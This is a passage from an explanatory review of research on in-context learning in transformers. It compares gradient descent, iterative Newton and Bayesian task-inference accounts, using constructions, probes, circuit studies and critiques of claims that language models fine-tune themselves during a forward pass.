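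The other set of probes gives more specific evidence. These probes looked for the product of the current observation and the approximate inverse matrix, which the preparatory layers of the multi-layer construction compute. They recovered this product more accurately from deeper layers. A network that didn't use the inverse would be unlikely to compute it.

Von Oswald and colleagues then repeated the analysis on transformers with softmax, feed-forward networks and layer normalization, and gave them each observation as a separate token. The first layer learned to attend only to the current and previous tokens, so a probe could read the previous observation from the current token almost perfectly. This gave the later layers the input-target pairs they need.

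To check whether those layers made much use of the softmax, the researchers replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. From the second layer on, the replacement hardly changed the error, as long as the observations had enough dimensions. Replacing the first layer did change the error, as expected, because that layer copies tokens.

The linearity of the later layers also counts against the rival explanation that the transformer uses a full induction head, which finds earlier observations similar to the current one and predicts a blend of what followed them. Such a head needs a strongly nonlinear softmax to pick out the best matches. It also becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, whereas a linear model fitted by least squares loses little accuracy.

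The error curves gave the closest match in outputs. Over a sequence, the error of a 3-layer softmax transformer fell almost exactly as it did for 3 steps of the multi-layer construction, and a 7-layer transformer matched 7 steps. Most of these steps prepare the input, so they are not 3 and 7 steps of plain gradient descent. The comparison avoids the main weakness of the GD++ result, because the researchers tuned the construction's settings to predict as well as possible rather than fitting them to the transformer.

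The agreement was similar when the network received only part of the system's state and when the system was nonlinear. In the nonlinear case, the comparison algorithm was given the correct features of each state in advance, whereas the transformer had to learn them. Two other findings were consistent with these results. A specially designed "mesa-layer", which solves the inner regression exactly, predicted better than much deeper stacks of ordinary layers. The trained transformers could also learn from regression prompts, though less efficiently because they wrongly paired each target with the next, unrelated input.

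### What mathematicians have proved

For one linear layer, proofs support the experiments. Several papers from 2023 and 2024 show that the weights with the lowest possible training loss on linear regression prompts carry out one step of gradient descent, in some cases with preconditioning. These results don't establish that training reaches those weights, since it could get stuck at worse ones. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training on regression prompts does reach the lowest loss from suitable starting weights, if training is idealized as taking infinitely small steps.

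In sequence prediction, what a transformer learns depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* studies noiseless sequences in which each observation is the previous one multiplied by a fixed diagonal matrix that leaves the size of every coordinate unchanged. Idealized training produces a linear layer that performs exactly one step of gradient descent from zero, provided the first observation meets a certain condition. The condition holds, for example, if the coordinates of that observation are drawn independently from the same distribution with an average of zero. The proof also assumes that the weights start in a particular diagonal pattern, but simulations with ordinary random starting weights gave a similar structure.

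Without the condition, the result can fail. If every sequence starts from the same vector of ones, the trained layer does not carry out a plain gradient step. In simulations, its matrices had large diagonal entries but also many nonzero off-diagonal ones, which the paper interprets as a kind of preconditioned gradient descent. The plain step returned only when the analysis held the off-diagonal entries at zero. An earlier proof for this setting had assumed diagonal matrices, which ruled out the preconditioned alternative.

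The same paper shows that a layer can carry out gradient descent and still predict badly. When the first observation comes from a normal distribution, the trained layer's prediction for each coordinate is on average a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence is. With a long context, the gradient step multiplies the correct answer by $a\,x^2$, where $x$ is the coordinate's starting value and $a$ is the learned step size. Training sets $a$ to the average of $x^4$ divided by the average of $x^6$, which for a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ is $1/(5\sigma^2)$. The average of $x^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so the average factor is 1/5.

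Training settles on such a small step because a larger one would badly overshoot on the few sequences with large starting values. This conflict disappears if all nonzero starting values have the same size. The paper gives an example with a single nonzero starting coordinate, where the same algorithm recovers the sequence exactly.

### Newton's method

The main rival to gradient descent as an account of deep networks is a faster algorithm. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that transformers learn something much closer to iterative Newton, a method that approximates the exact least-squares formula. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), that formula is 10/5. Iterative Newton starts from a guess $M$ for 1/5 and improves it by

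$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k$$

where $S$ is the sum of squared inputs (5 here), or the corresponding matrix if the inputs are vectors. The in-context model's weight is then 10 times $M$. The table compares this method with gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.2, with both starting from a weight of 1. The right answer is 2.

| Updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
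| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error with each step. Iterative Newton squares the error, measured as a fraction of the answer, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. The difference is even greater when the condition number is high, because the number of gradient steps needed grows in proportion to it, while the number of Newton steps grows only with its logarithm.

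Fu and colleagues used the same kind of softmax transformer as Garg and colleagues. To measure the network's progress after each layer, they trained a separate readout that turned that layer's activations into a prediction. They then compared the errors of these predictions with those of each algorithm after different numbers of steps. They also fitted a linear model to the network's answers on many queries to work out the weights its predictions implied.

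Each middle layer made about as much progress as three steps of the iterative Newton method. Gradient descent would have needed hundreds of steps to match some individual layers. The transformer also performed well on ill-conditioned data, which slows gradient descent but hardly affects Newton's method.

This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in deep softmax networks. The evidence for Newton's method is weaker, because it relies on matching outputs and on readouts added after training. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out iterative Newton, but their construction performs one iteration per layer. Each of the trained middle layers made about as much progress as three iterations, so they can't be following that construction exactly.

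The two accounts of deep networks also overlap. Iterative Newton approximates the inverse of a matrix computed from the inputs, and so do the preparatory layers in the 2023 construction by von Oswald and colleagues. GD++ resembles a very short version of the same approximation. After the first version of Fu and colleagues' paper, other researchers found a variant of gradient descent that imitates iterative Newton by approximating the inverse implicitly. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and count it as support for their view, because the variant converges at the faster rate.

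## Is the network optimizing, or is it weighing hypotheses it already holds?

On one account, the network fits a model to the examples in the prompt, using a method such as gradient descent or Newton's method. On another, pretraining teaches the network a range of possible tasks, and the examples only indicate which of them applies. In some cases the two accounts lead to the same formula, and then the network's answers can't show which account is right.

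### Inferring the task from the examples

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Xie, Liang and colleagues applied this idea to prompts in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to do so.

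Their example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although its training did not explicitly teach it to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that biographies typically move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing, and it can use the same ability on the prompt. They call the thing it infers a concept. For a finite list of concepts, the prediction is

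$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concept}}p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})$$

The last factor is the posterior. As the examples accumulate, it concentrates on the concept that fits them best.

Prompts can mislead the inference because they contain transitions that are unlikely in ordinary text. A biography, for example, would hardly continue from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided each example carries more information about the right concept than these odd transitions obscure. The proof assumes the model has learned the statistics of its pretraining text perfectly.

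They tested the theory on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Transformers trained on this text became more accurate when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. When the text came from a single concept, extra examples didn't help, and networks trained on all five concepts failed on prompts from new ones. LSTMs, an older type of network that processes tokens one at a time, also learned in context and usually did better than the transformers, so the effect does not depend on attention. The theory doesn't explain why a 16-layer transformer scored 84.7% in context and a 12-layer one 81.2%, although both predicted held-out pretraining text equally well.

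The theory specifies which prediction a well-trained network should make, but not how the network calculates it. A network could in principle reach the Bayesian answer by gradient descent.

### One answer from two calculations

The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) show how closely the accounts can agree. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 chooses the slope $W$ that minimizes

$$(2-W)^2+(4-2W)^2+W^2$$

The minimum is at $W = 10/(5+1) = 10/6$, or about 1.67. Without the penalty the answer would be 10/5 = 2.

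For the Bayesian calculation, suppose that slopes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that every target contains random noise with variance 1. After the two examples, the probability of each slope is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\left[(2-W)^2+(4-2W)^2+W^2\right]\right)$$

The expression in square brackets is the ridge loss. The posterior is therefore a normal distribution, with its peak and mean both at 10/6. Minimizing the penalized error and averaging over all possible slopes both give 5 for a query of 3, so a network that answers 5 might have done either.

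The agreement depends on the prior. Suppose instead that pretraining had contained only two rules, $y = 3x$ and $y = -x$, in equal numbers. The squared errors on the two pairs total 5 for the first rule and 45 for the second, which makes the first about 485 million times more probable. The Bayesian prediction for a query of 3 is then almost exactly 9, although the pairs follow $y = 2x$ and the right answer is 6. More examples of $y = 2x$ would increase confidence in $y = 3x$, whereas a fitted slope would approach 2.

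Retrieving a task takes fewer examples than fitting a model if the network has already stored the right rule, but retrieval can't produce a new rule.

### Copying and task recognition

Researchers have found two mechanisms inside language models that don't obviously involve gradient descent or a calculation of probabilities. One, the induction head, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), continues a pattern by copying. If the prompt contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the induction head raises the probability of "sat". An earlier attention layer first adds to each token information about the token before it. The induction head then attends to positions that followed an earlier "cat" and copies the token there. This works on sequences that never occurred in training, because the copied token comes from the prompt.

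The 2022 paper also argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, including in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides causal evidence from one task, predicting made-up sequences of tokens. With all induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-weight model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. The result may not carry over to prompts that require translation or classification, where copying earlier tokens isn't enough.

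Training can produce induction heads from a simple objective. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task and found that changes along only three directions in weight space accounted for the head's appearance. The training time before the head appeared grew with the square of the prompt's length.

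The second mechanism is a compact summary of the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that language models often compress the examples into a single vector, which then determines how the network processes the query. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to a small number of attention heads. They extracted it by averaging the outputs of these heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. When they inserted it while the model processed a query without examples, the model performed the task. This also worked in ordinary text that looked nothing like the original prompts. The vectors often contained information about the range of possible outputs, but that information alone was not enough to reconstruct the vectors.

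*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that few-shot learning in larger models depends mainly on the heads that carry function vectors rather than on induction heads. The function-vector heads may develop from induction heads during training.

A task vector is consistent with both retrieval and optimization. It could be a label for a task that the later layers can already perform, or it could be a compact summary of the examples, like the fitted slope 10/6, which would also transfer the rule if inserted into another calculation. To distinguish the two, we need to know whether the vector can represent tasks that were absent from training.

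### How many tasks it takes to generalize

Regression allows a direct test because researchers can control which rules a network encounters. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a fixed set of linear rules with eight weights each, using prompts of up to 16 noisy examples. They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. One weighs only the rules in the training set, as in the case with slopes of 3 and −1. The other, ridge regression, is the best predictor if any rule from a normal distribution could occur.

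With up to about 64 training rules, the network closely matched the memorizing predictor. It was nearly perfect on those rules and poor on new ones. With more rules, it began to outperform the memorizing predictor on new ones. Further training on the same rules made the network more like the memorizing predictor when there were 16,384 rules or fewer, but with 32,768 or more it made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorization would have given a lower training loss.

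Raventós and colleagues tested whether imprecise memorization of the rules could explain the result. They built a memorizing predictor that replaced each stored rule with a cloud of similar rules, and chose the size of the clouds to give the best results on new rules. The network still did better. The threshold also grew only in proportion to the number of weights in each rule, at least between 8 and 32 weights, although the number of rules needed to cover the space of possible rules grows exponentially.

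Raventós and colleagues called this learning "non-Bayesian" because the network departs from the best prediction for its own training set. But ridge regression is itself Bayesian, with a normal prior over all rules. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that one should instead ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They studied three tasks: regression, classification, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. In each case they modelled the network's output as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor $M$ and a generalizing predictor $G$. After $N$ training steps, the weights follow

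$$\log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training data. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the two predictors' complexity as the compressed size of their code and data. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the network's predictions.

At the start of training, $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and favours the simpler generalizing predictor. As training continues, the first term grows, and the memorizing predictor can take over because it fits the training data better. This explains why some networks in earlier experiments learned to handle new tasks and later lost the ability. With more tasks, the memorizing predictor has more to store, so it takes over later.

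With only three fitted numbers per set of training runs, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' regression predictions on average, and it did about as well on the other two tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are many training tasks. In Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiments, the networks kept drifting slowly towards memorization even then.

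The formula needs no access to the network's weights. This makes it useful for prediction, but its success can't show that the network contains two separate predictors or calculates any probabilities.

### Different circuits for memorizing and generalizing

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the circuits behind this behaviour. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The network had to predict the next state without being told which chain had produced the sequence. It used one of four strategies, all observed in earlier work, depending on the number of chains and the training time.

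| Strategy | What it measures in the sequence | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | From those frequencies |
| 2-Gen | Which state follows which | From what followed the current state before |
| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | Identifies a training chain and uses its stored table |
| 2-Mem | Which state follows which | Identifies a training chain and uses its stored table |

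Every network began with 1-Gen. A network trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorized them, first through 1-Mem and then gradually through 2-Mem. With more chains, it switched abruptly to 2-Gen and could predict sequences from chains it had never encountered. Up to about 7,000 chains, this ability was temporary, and longer training led to 2-Mem. Above that number, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to keep generalizing indefinitely. They extrapolated the 7,000 figure from how long generalization lasted with fewer chains, and a second method gave about 5,000.

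To find the circuits, the researchers took connections one at a time, replaced the signal along each with its average, and measured how the predictions changed. The 2-Gen strategy uses a statistical version of an induction head. If the current state has occurred four times and state C followed it three times, the circuit gives C a probability of about three quarters.

In the 2-Mem circuit, by contrast, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and attention in the second layer averages these codes into a task vector. A feed-forward network then combines the task vector with the current state to produce the stored transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network's predictions then followed the first chain's transition probabilities. Linear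 probes suggested that the vector encodes how probable each stored chain is, rather than the transition frequencies. This is unusually direct evidence of a network weighing hypotheses it already holds, because it comes from the network's activations as well as its outputs.

The threshold near 94 chains results from a race between circuits. Slowing down the learning of the 2-Gen circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorization, raised it about tenfold. Close to the threshold, some networks soon developed the 2-Gen circuit and others never did, even when they were trained on the same chains from different random starting weights. A theory of which predictor is best for the data can't explain that difference on its own. The upper threshold seems to reflect capacity, mainly how many task vectors the last feed-forward network can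 turn into the right probabilities.

A task vector can also support generalization. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that had no induction head and could only average codes for pairs of states. When trained on enough chains, with a vector large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities, it learned to predict new chains almost as well as possible. The same kind of circuit can retrieve a stored task or summarize a new one, depending on its size and training data. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that competing strategies can share parts of their circuits, and suggests that recognizing a task and learning one may differ less than researchers thought.

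### When "optimization" is only one description

Many ordinary calculations solve an optimization problem without searching for the solution. The average of a list of numbers is the value with the smallest total squared distance from them, but a program can find it by adding and dividing, without computing any distances. Similarly, the 2-Gen circuit computes transition frequencies, which are the probabilities that minimize the prediction loss on the transitions so far. It does this by matching states and averaging what followed them, without evaluating that loss or comparing candidate tables of probabilities.

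A network could likewise get 10/6 by adding up products and dividing. This answer would minimize the ridge loss and equal the posterior mean, but the network would not have to represent the loss or a collection of possible slopes. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, so a network doesn't qualify just because its answer is optimal. Matching a Bayesian formula also doesn't show that the network stores hypotheses.

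The two descriptions also sometimes predict the same mistakes. Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on linear and quadratic rules, never mixing the two in one prompt, then tested them on prompts that switched from linear to quadratic examples. The more linear examples came first, the worse the quadratic predictions were. A Bayesian would expect this because each training prompt contained a single rule. But a network that minimized the error over the whole prompt would also have trouble, because the linear examples would still count towards the loss.

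The descriptions lead to different predictions in other cases. The single linear layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained made the same errors as one step of gradient descent on prompts where an ideal Bayesian predictor would have made none, so gradient descent is the better description there.

Large language models also depart from the Bayesian ideal. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply priors for statistical models, cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. For example, if a Bayesian forecaster gives a 70% chance of heads on the first toss of a coin, its forecast for the second toss, averaged over the possible results of the first, must also be 70%. Violating this rule counts against exact Bayesian inference, but it is not evidence for gradient descent,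 since a network can fail to be Bayesian in many other ways.

A 2020 dispute over whether trained agents learn or merely condition on their observations arose from a similar ambiguity. To show that a network represents an objective, researchers would have to find the loss, or the errors it depends on, in the activations, and show that changing those values changes what the network fits.

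## Does this happen in large language models trained on text?

Nobody has shown that it does. The regression networks learned from prompts full of numerical examples, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Some researchers have argued that pretrained language models also perform gradient descent when they process a prompt, but some of their evidence would look much the same for a network with random weights.

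### The claim that GPT fine-tunes itself

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the boldest claim, that a GPT model in effect fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt. On this account, gradient descent changes the language model itself rather than a small in-context model such as $y = Wx$.

Their argument drops the softmax and uses the same regrouping that turns linear attention into fast weights. Let $X'$ hold the vectors of the example tokens and $X$ the vectors of the query's own tokens. The output of an attention head for a query vector $q$ is then

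$$W_VX(W_KX)^{\top}q+W_VX'(W_KX')^{\top}q=(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$$

$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the matrix the head would apply if the prompt contained no examples (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning). $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ is the sum, over the example tokens, of each token's value times its key. The weights of a linear layer trained by gradient descent have the same form, because they equal the initial weights plus a sum of products of errors and inputs. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the attention values as errors and call them "meta-gradients".

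This is the weak point of the argument, because the regrouping works for any linear attention head, whatever its weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values are errors only because of the particular entries in $W_V$. Dai and colleagues give no such reason to think GPT's values are errors.

The case therefore depends on their experiments. They used two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification datasets, most of them about the sentiment of a sentence. In one condition, the prompt contained up to 32 examples. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. They then compared how each method changed the model's behaviour:

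- **Answers.** In-context learning gave the right answer to 86% (smaller model) and 89% (larger model) of the questions that only fine-tuning had enabled the model to answer.
- **Attention outputs.** The two methods changed these vectors in slightly similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about 0 for random changes.
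- **Attention within the query.** In the smaller model, the attention pattern with examples in the prompt had a similarity of 0.44 to the fine-tuned model's pattern and 0.34 to the original model's.
- **Attention to the examples.** The two methods ranked the example tokens in a weakly similar order, with correlations of about 0.2.

The overlap in answers is less impressive than it looks. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model's overlap was 91.8%, but with examples in the prompt it got 92.7% of all the questions right. An unrelated method with the same accuracy could have had about the same overlap. On SST5, a harder version of the task, the overlap of 66.7% was well above the overall accuracy of 45.0%, so the two methods have something in common there, but that is probably true of any two methods that push a model towards the right labels.

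The accuracies also don't suggest that fine-tuning and in-context learning follow the same procedure. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy on SST2 from 70.5% to 73.9%, while putting the same examples in the prompt raised it to 92.7%.

Dai and colleagues found further support by modifying attention. They added a running average of past values, by analogy with momentum, a common refinement of gradient descent. In a model with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, they note that the change also makes the model favour recent tokens. This is known to help with language modelling and could account for the whole improvement.

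### Untrained networks have similar scores

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-weight model and found a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length one before subtracting the vector for the prompt without examples, which can make unrelated changes look similar. If a random change doubles a vector's length, scaling it back halves the original part. Subtracting the whole original then leaves minus one half of it, and a second random change of the same size leaves the same remainder. Two such changes have a similarity of 0.25, higher than both averages Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the trained model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

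They also corrected the attention measure to compare changes in attention rather than the attention patterns themselves. They then applied both measures to an untrained network, which can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have a cause other than a learned optimizer.

| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Attention, trained | Attention, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
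| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The trained and untrained networks both average about 0.09 for attention outputs. For attention patterns, the trained network scores higher on three datasets and about the same on the other two. Training seems to make attention under the two methods more alike, but this is far from showing that the model computes a gradient.

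Deutch and colleagues also identified a reason why a forward pass can't copy ordinary fine-tuning. Each layer in a forward pass receives information only from earlier layers, but a layer's gradient in fine-tuning also depends on later layers, because it measures how changing that layer would affect the final output. They tried a version of gradient descent that avoids this problem by turning each layer's output into a prediction of the next token and updating the layer on that prediction's loss alone. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention. These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues couldn't rule out incidental causes for the increase, such as the larger updates this method makes.

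Deutch and colleagues' results count against the claim that the model fine-tunes itself, but not against the more modest claim that some layers fit a small in-context model. They point out that researchers call both processes "gradient descent". For the regression model $y = Wx$, the gradient is a short formula that one attention layer can compute, but the gradient of a whole transformer is far more complicated. Other researchers have shown that a transformer can be built to train a smaller transformer during its forward pass, but Deutch and colleagues knew of no evidence that real language models do this.

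### Training on text instead of regression

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguished two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on the examples. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do this for any well-defined task. They argued that the constructions and regression experiments support only the first.

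One reason is that the regression networks were trained on prompts of the same form as the test prompts, and ordinary text rarely has that form. The 2023 experiments by von Oswald and colleagues partly address this objection, because those networks learned only to predict the next observation. But all their sequences came from simple dynamical systems, where fitting a model to the sequence so far is a very good way to predict what comes next.

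Language tasks can also require knowledge that the prompt doesn't contain. No procedure could work out the French for "goodbye" from "hello->bonjour" and "thank you->merci". The model must have learned the word in pretraining, and the examples can only help it identify the task. It might still identify the task by gradient descent, but the loss and the adjustable quantity would have to differ from those in the regression experiments.

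*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the theory as unsettled even for regression. It cites experiments in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed when the distribution of prompts changed. These failures are evidence that the transformers had not learned an exact least-squares algorithm. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, which can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, as von Oswald and colleagues' single linear layer did.

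Shen and colleagues then compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights. The construction's query and key matrices contain a 1 for each entry of the input and 0 everywhere else. If inputs and targets each had 4,096 entries, the size of LLaMA's token vectors, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of the value matrix. LLaMA's matrices have a much smaller share of values near zero.

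This shows that LLaMA doesn't contain the construction in its original form, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm. How many zeros a matrix has depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its information. For example, the first of these matrices picks out the first coordinate of a two-entry vector, and the second does the same job after a rotation of the coordinates by 45 degrees:

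$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The second matrix has no zeros. Training does not particularly favor networks that keep inputs and targets in separate coordinates, so a language model could carry out the same calculation with dense matrices.

Shen and colleagues also observed that during part of the training of GPT-J, another language model, its ability to classify news articles from examples hardly changed while its attention weights kept changing. They concluded that in-context learning doesn't depend on one particular set of weights. But this evidence has a similar problem, because many sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm. The weights could therefore change without changing how the model learns from a prompt.

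### The order of the examples

The order of the examples affects a language model's output, but it makes no difference to full-batch gradient descent, which averages the slopes from all the examples before taking a step. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same 8 news examples in 10 different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They argued that equivalent algorithms must respond to reordering in the same way, which rules out full-batch gradient descent.

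Deutch and colleagues replied that the objection no longer applies if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as it did in the fine-tuning by Dai and colleagues. The result of this method, called online gradient descent, depends on the order of the examples. Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 4), which no single slope fits exactly, the learning rate is 0.2 and $W$ starts at 0. Taking (1, 3) first moves $W$ to 0.6 and then to 1.72. Taking (2, 4) first moves it to 1.6 and then to 1.88. A full-batch step gives 1.1 in either order.

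The mask over later positions also makes the order of examples matter in language models. In a single linear layer, the mask doesn't affect the query, because the query comes last and can attend to every example. With more layers, order matters because the first step at each position uses only the examples so far, as in the networks that predict the next observation. A masked network could therefore take a form of gradient step at every layer and still give different answers when the examples are reordered.

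The reply refutes the general argument but doesn't account for all of the evidence. Shen and colleagues also tested two order-dependent training methods, stochastic gradient descent and a popular variant called Adam, and found that in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order than either. This discrepancy is real, but its size depends on settings such as the learning rate, since a higher rate generally gives the last examples more influence. The comparison is also with fine-tuning the language model itself, so it is weaker evidence about a small in-context model that exists only in the activations.

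In a further experiment, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on between 1 and 8 examples, with 200 passes through the data, and compared the ten most likely next tokens with those from in-context learning. They also tried changing only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer, in case the model learned in context was located there. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the top ten less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did. However, most fine-tuned versions with different learning rates and training times also had little overlap with one another, so by this measure two runs of gradient descent would often not be equivalent either.

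The difference in accuracy is more informative. Fine-tuning on 8 examples gave only 42% accuracy on the news dataset. Using 512 examples raised this to 69%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. If in-context learning worked by fine-tuning the model on 8 examples, the model should overfit them too.

The critique therefore succeeds against the claim that language models fine-tune themselves. It also shows that results from regression networks don't automatically apply to models trained on text. But some layers might still fit a small model to the examples in the prompt, perhaps one example at a time. Shen and colleagues couldn't test every part of the network that might contain such a model, and they called the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "an open hypothesis".

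### Context as a change to the weights

A later theory gives an exact sense in which a prompt acts like a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for a token without the context, and $a+\delta$ its output with the context. The feed-forward network would give the same result without the context if $W$ changed by

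$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

This works because $\Delta W\,a=W\delta$, so $(W+\Delta W)\,a=W(a+\delta)$. The change is small in the sense that it has rank one, meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. It also has the smallest entries overall of any matrix that satisfies the equation. In networks that add the attention output directly to the result, a bias term must also change.

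For example, with single numbers, suppose the weight is 3 and the context changes the attention output from 2 to 4. The product changes from 6 to 12. Raising the weight to 6 and leaving the attention output at 2 would also give 12.

Doubling the weight would have the same effect as the context whether the weight were 3, 7 or a random number. Dherin and colleagues say the result holds for any prompt and any weights, "including initialization", that is, before any training. It also holds if another type of layer replaces attention. Because the result is true of untrained networks too, it can't show that training produced an optimizer.

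Dherin and colleagues also rewrote these weight changes as gradient descent. If the tokens of the context arrive one at a time, each changes the equivalent weight a little, and every change can be written as a gradient step on some loss. But any sequence of numbers can be written this way. If a weight goes from 3 to 6 and then to 5, these are gradient steps with a learning rate of 1, first on the loss $-3W$ and then on the loss $W$. Each loss is constructed from the step it is supposed to explain, and there needn't be a single loss that the whole sequence reduces. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form is "an algebraic consequence" of adding up the changes. They see the substance of the result as the fact that each step measures how much one more token affects the attention output.

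The equivalent weight change also differs from fine-tuning because it depends on the token the network is processing, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. If the same context changed another token's attention output from 1 to 4, the weight would have to be 12 instead of 6. In a one-layer regression network, Dherin and colleagues could approximate the separate changes with a single change, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more queries, up to 100.

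Two of their other results do depend on the weights. With a particular choice of weights in a linear attention layer, the equivalent change is one step of gradient descent on squared error, much as in the earlier construction. In a transformer trained on regression, the equivalent changes reduced the error about as fast as explicit fine-tuning and pointed in similar directions. This is some evidence that the trained network was doing something like gradient descent, but it again comes from regression.

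*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the algebra to the designs of current language models. The researchers tested it on versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion weights and on a Falcon model. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The researchers removed the prompt, calculated new weights for each token of the answer, and got almost exactly the same output probabilities as with the prompt. This confirms that the formula works in real models, but it doesn't show which algorithm the models use, because the researchers had to run each model with the prompt first to calculate the changes. They also note that infinitely many other weight changes would have given the same output.

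### Looking for an error signal

A better test would look for prediction errors in a language model's activations and check whether the model uses them. The test could use structural priming, the tendency to repeat a sentence structure that has just occurred. After "I gave a book to her", a speaker is more likely to say "I sent a letter to him" and less likely to say "I sent him a letter". In people, the effect is stronger when the first sentence's structure is unusual for its verb. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found the same pattern in language models.

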